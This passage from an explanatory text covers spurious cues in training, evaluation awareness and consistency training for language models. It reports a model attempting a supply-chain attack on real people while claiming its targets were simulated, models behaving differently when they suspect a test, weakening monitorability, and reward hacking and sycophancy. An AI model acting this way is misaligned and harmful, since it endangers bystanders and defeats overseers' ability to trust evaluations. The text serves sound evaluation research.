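In the support model example, the fixed text appears in every conversation, but text can also be fixed within each kind of task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter helps. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question but to no mathematics problem. One cue looked like a reference number from a web index, another was the word "reference" in brackets, and a third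 was an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

So P(cue | factual) = 1 and P(cue | mathematics) = 0, and overlap fails in both contexts. The training data contain no mathematics questions with the cue and no factual questions without it, so a policy that searches when the question needs facts and a policy that searches when the cue is present both fit the data.

The researchers then added the cue to mathematics problems. The table gives the search rate in per cent on problems like those in training (DeepMath) and on school word problems (GSM8K).

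| Cue | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index number | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| "Reference" | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| Answer tags | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

Before training, the model almost never searched on these problems, with or without a cue. The unnecessary searches are easy to overlook because the model can ignore what it finds. With the web-index cue, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on DeepMath and 1.4 on GSM8K.

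Missing overlap made the shortcut possible but did not always produce it. Attaching cues that suggested programming to every mathematics problem in training hardly increased the use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, since the model's accuracy during training stayed roughly flat in mathematics but rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions. When they moved the programming cues to the factual questions, which the model did learn, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Overlap was missing in the same way with the search-like cues, so the cue's meaning, which the model knew from pretraining, seems to matter a lot.

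They also varied the share of cued training questions that were factual, using the answer tags.

| Share of cued questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut thus remained even when a fifth of the cued questions were counterexamples, whereas 1% to 10% was enough to remove it in the mazes. But each row is a single run of 30 training steps, fewer than two passes through the data, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% could move with another seed or longer training.

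The paper's remedy is to have another language model judge whether each tool call is necessary, and to subtract 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. Searches on cued mathematics problems then fell to 0.3% or less. This is a good result, but it depends on how the model generalizes, because training still contains no mathematics problem with a cue. The figures are also for mathematics, so they would look just as good if the model had stopped searching altogether. Adding the cue to some of the mathematics problems in training would be simpler, but someone must first have noticed the cue.

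### Tests as an input that hardly varies

Developers learn how a model behaves mostly by testing it. If the model can tell tests from real use, then being in a test is an input that stays constant across all the test results.

There is evidence that recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

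The figure means that the test provides little evidence about how the model behaves when it isn't considering a test. Suppose the institute had run 1,000 cases and seen no bad behaviour. The 960 cases in which the model considered a test would put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of bad behaviour in such cases, at 95% confidence. For the other 40, the limit would be about 7%. If the model considered a test in half of its real tasks, these limits would allow an overall rate of nearly 4%. This is a practical violation of overlap because the model sometimes doesn't mention a test, so more cases would narrow the limits. However, the 40 cases may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or less suspicious.

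The figure does not show that the model behaves worse outside tests. It also does not show that wondering about being tested is specific to tests, because showing that would require knowing the rate in real use. If the model also wondered about this in 96% of ordinary tasks, the remark would not distinguish tests from real use.

A model may also write that a task could be a test without believing that it is one, and carry on as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness of being tested from invariance, which means behaving the same either way. Only a lack of invariance makes test results misleading. Anthropic did report a measure closer to behaviour. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs in the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence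 a substantive choice. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. What a model writes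 about being in a test therefore doesn't reliably show what it believes, and the researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the reasoning mentions a simulation.

Written reasoning may also become a less useful measurement. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening. If a model stopped writing down its suspicions, it would score well below 96% even though it was just as suspicious as before.

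The more direct approach is to change the signs of a test and keep the task the same, as with the lamp. Evaluators can replay recorded real tasks, or replace placeholder names and implausible dates, and compare the model's actions. For the most dangerous behaviour, part of the gap is unavoidable because no responsible evaluator will give a model a real opportunity to do serious harm. Every such opportunity in the test data is therefore simulated, and the model may detect this.

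### Training for consistent answers

If a model behaves differently under different prompts, developers can train it to behave the same. For the robot, they did this with a penalty on D(x), the difference between its actions with the lamp on and off. The closest equivalent for text is bias-augmented consistency training, which doesn't require anyone to supply the right answer. The model first answers a plain prompt, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong solution.

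That convenience is also the weakness, because the method copies whatever the model does under the plain prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this method and six others on 108 models they had deliberately fine-tuned to have a fault. They trained each of four faults into seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each smaller model and one for each of the two largest. Some of the other methods sample several answers and train on the best-scoring one, and one has the model revise its own draft.

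Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, usually decreased, and with two of the methods it fell in 80% of runs. Emergent misalignment fell in about three quarters of runs with the methods that worked best on it. But sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased. Reliance on spurious correlations, the fault most like the ones in this section, showed almost no systematic change. These figures are shares of runs, so they don't show how large the changes were.

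Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes the fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and rarer if they are less likely to. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and the model picks the one with the highest confidence out of three. The chosen answer is sycophantic 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of the time if sycophantic answers always have higher confidence than the others, and 0.6³ = 22% of the time if they always have lower confidence.

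Selection explained only part of the results. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers without selection accounted for much of the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while selection and revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. Africa and Mani interpret the results more broadly to mean that pressure towards consistency tends to remove faults that vary between prompts and strengthen those that are stable.

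Consistency training is therefore a reasonable way to stop the date from affecting the answers of the company's support model, provided that the answers under 3 March are good. The engineers can check those answers first, because 3 March is the one date for which they have plenty of data. Consistency training is a poor choice for the tool descriptions, because adding a third tool is supposed to change what the model does.
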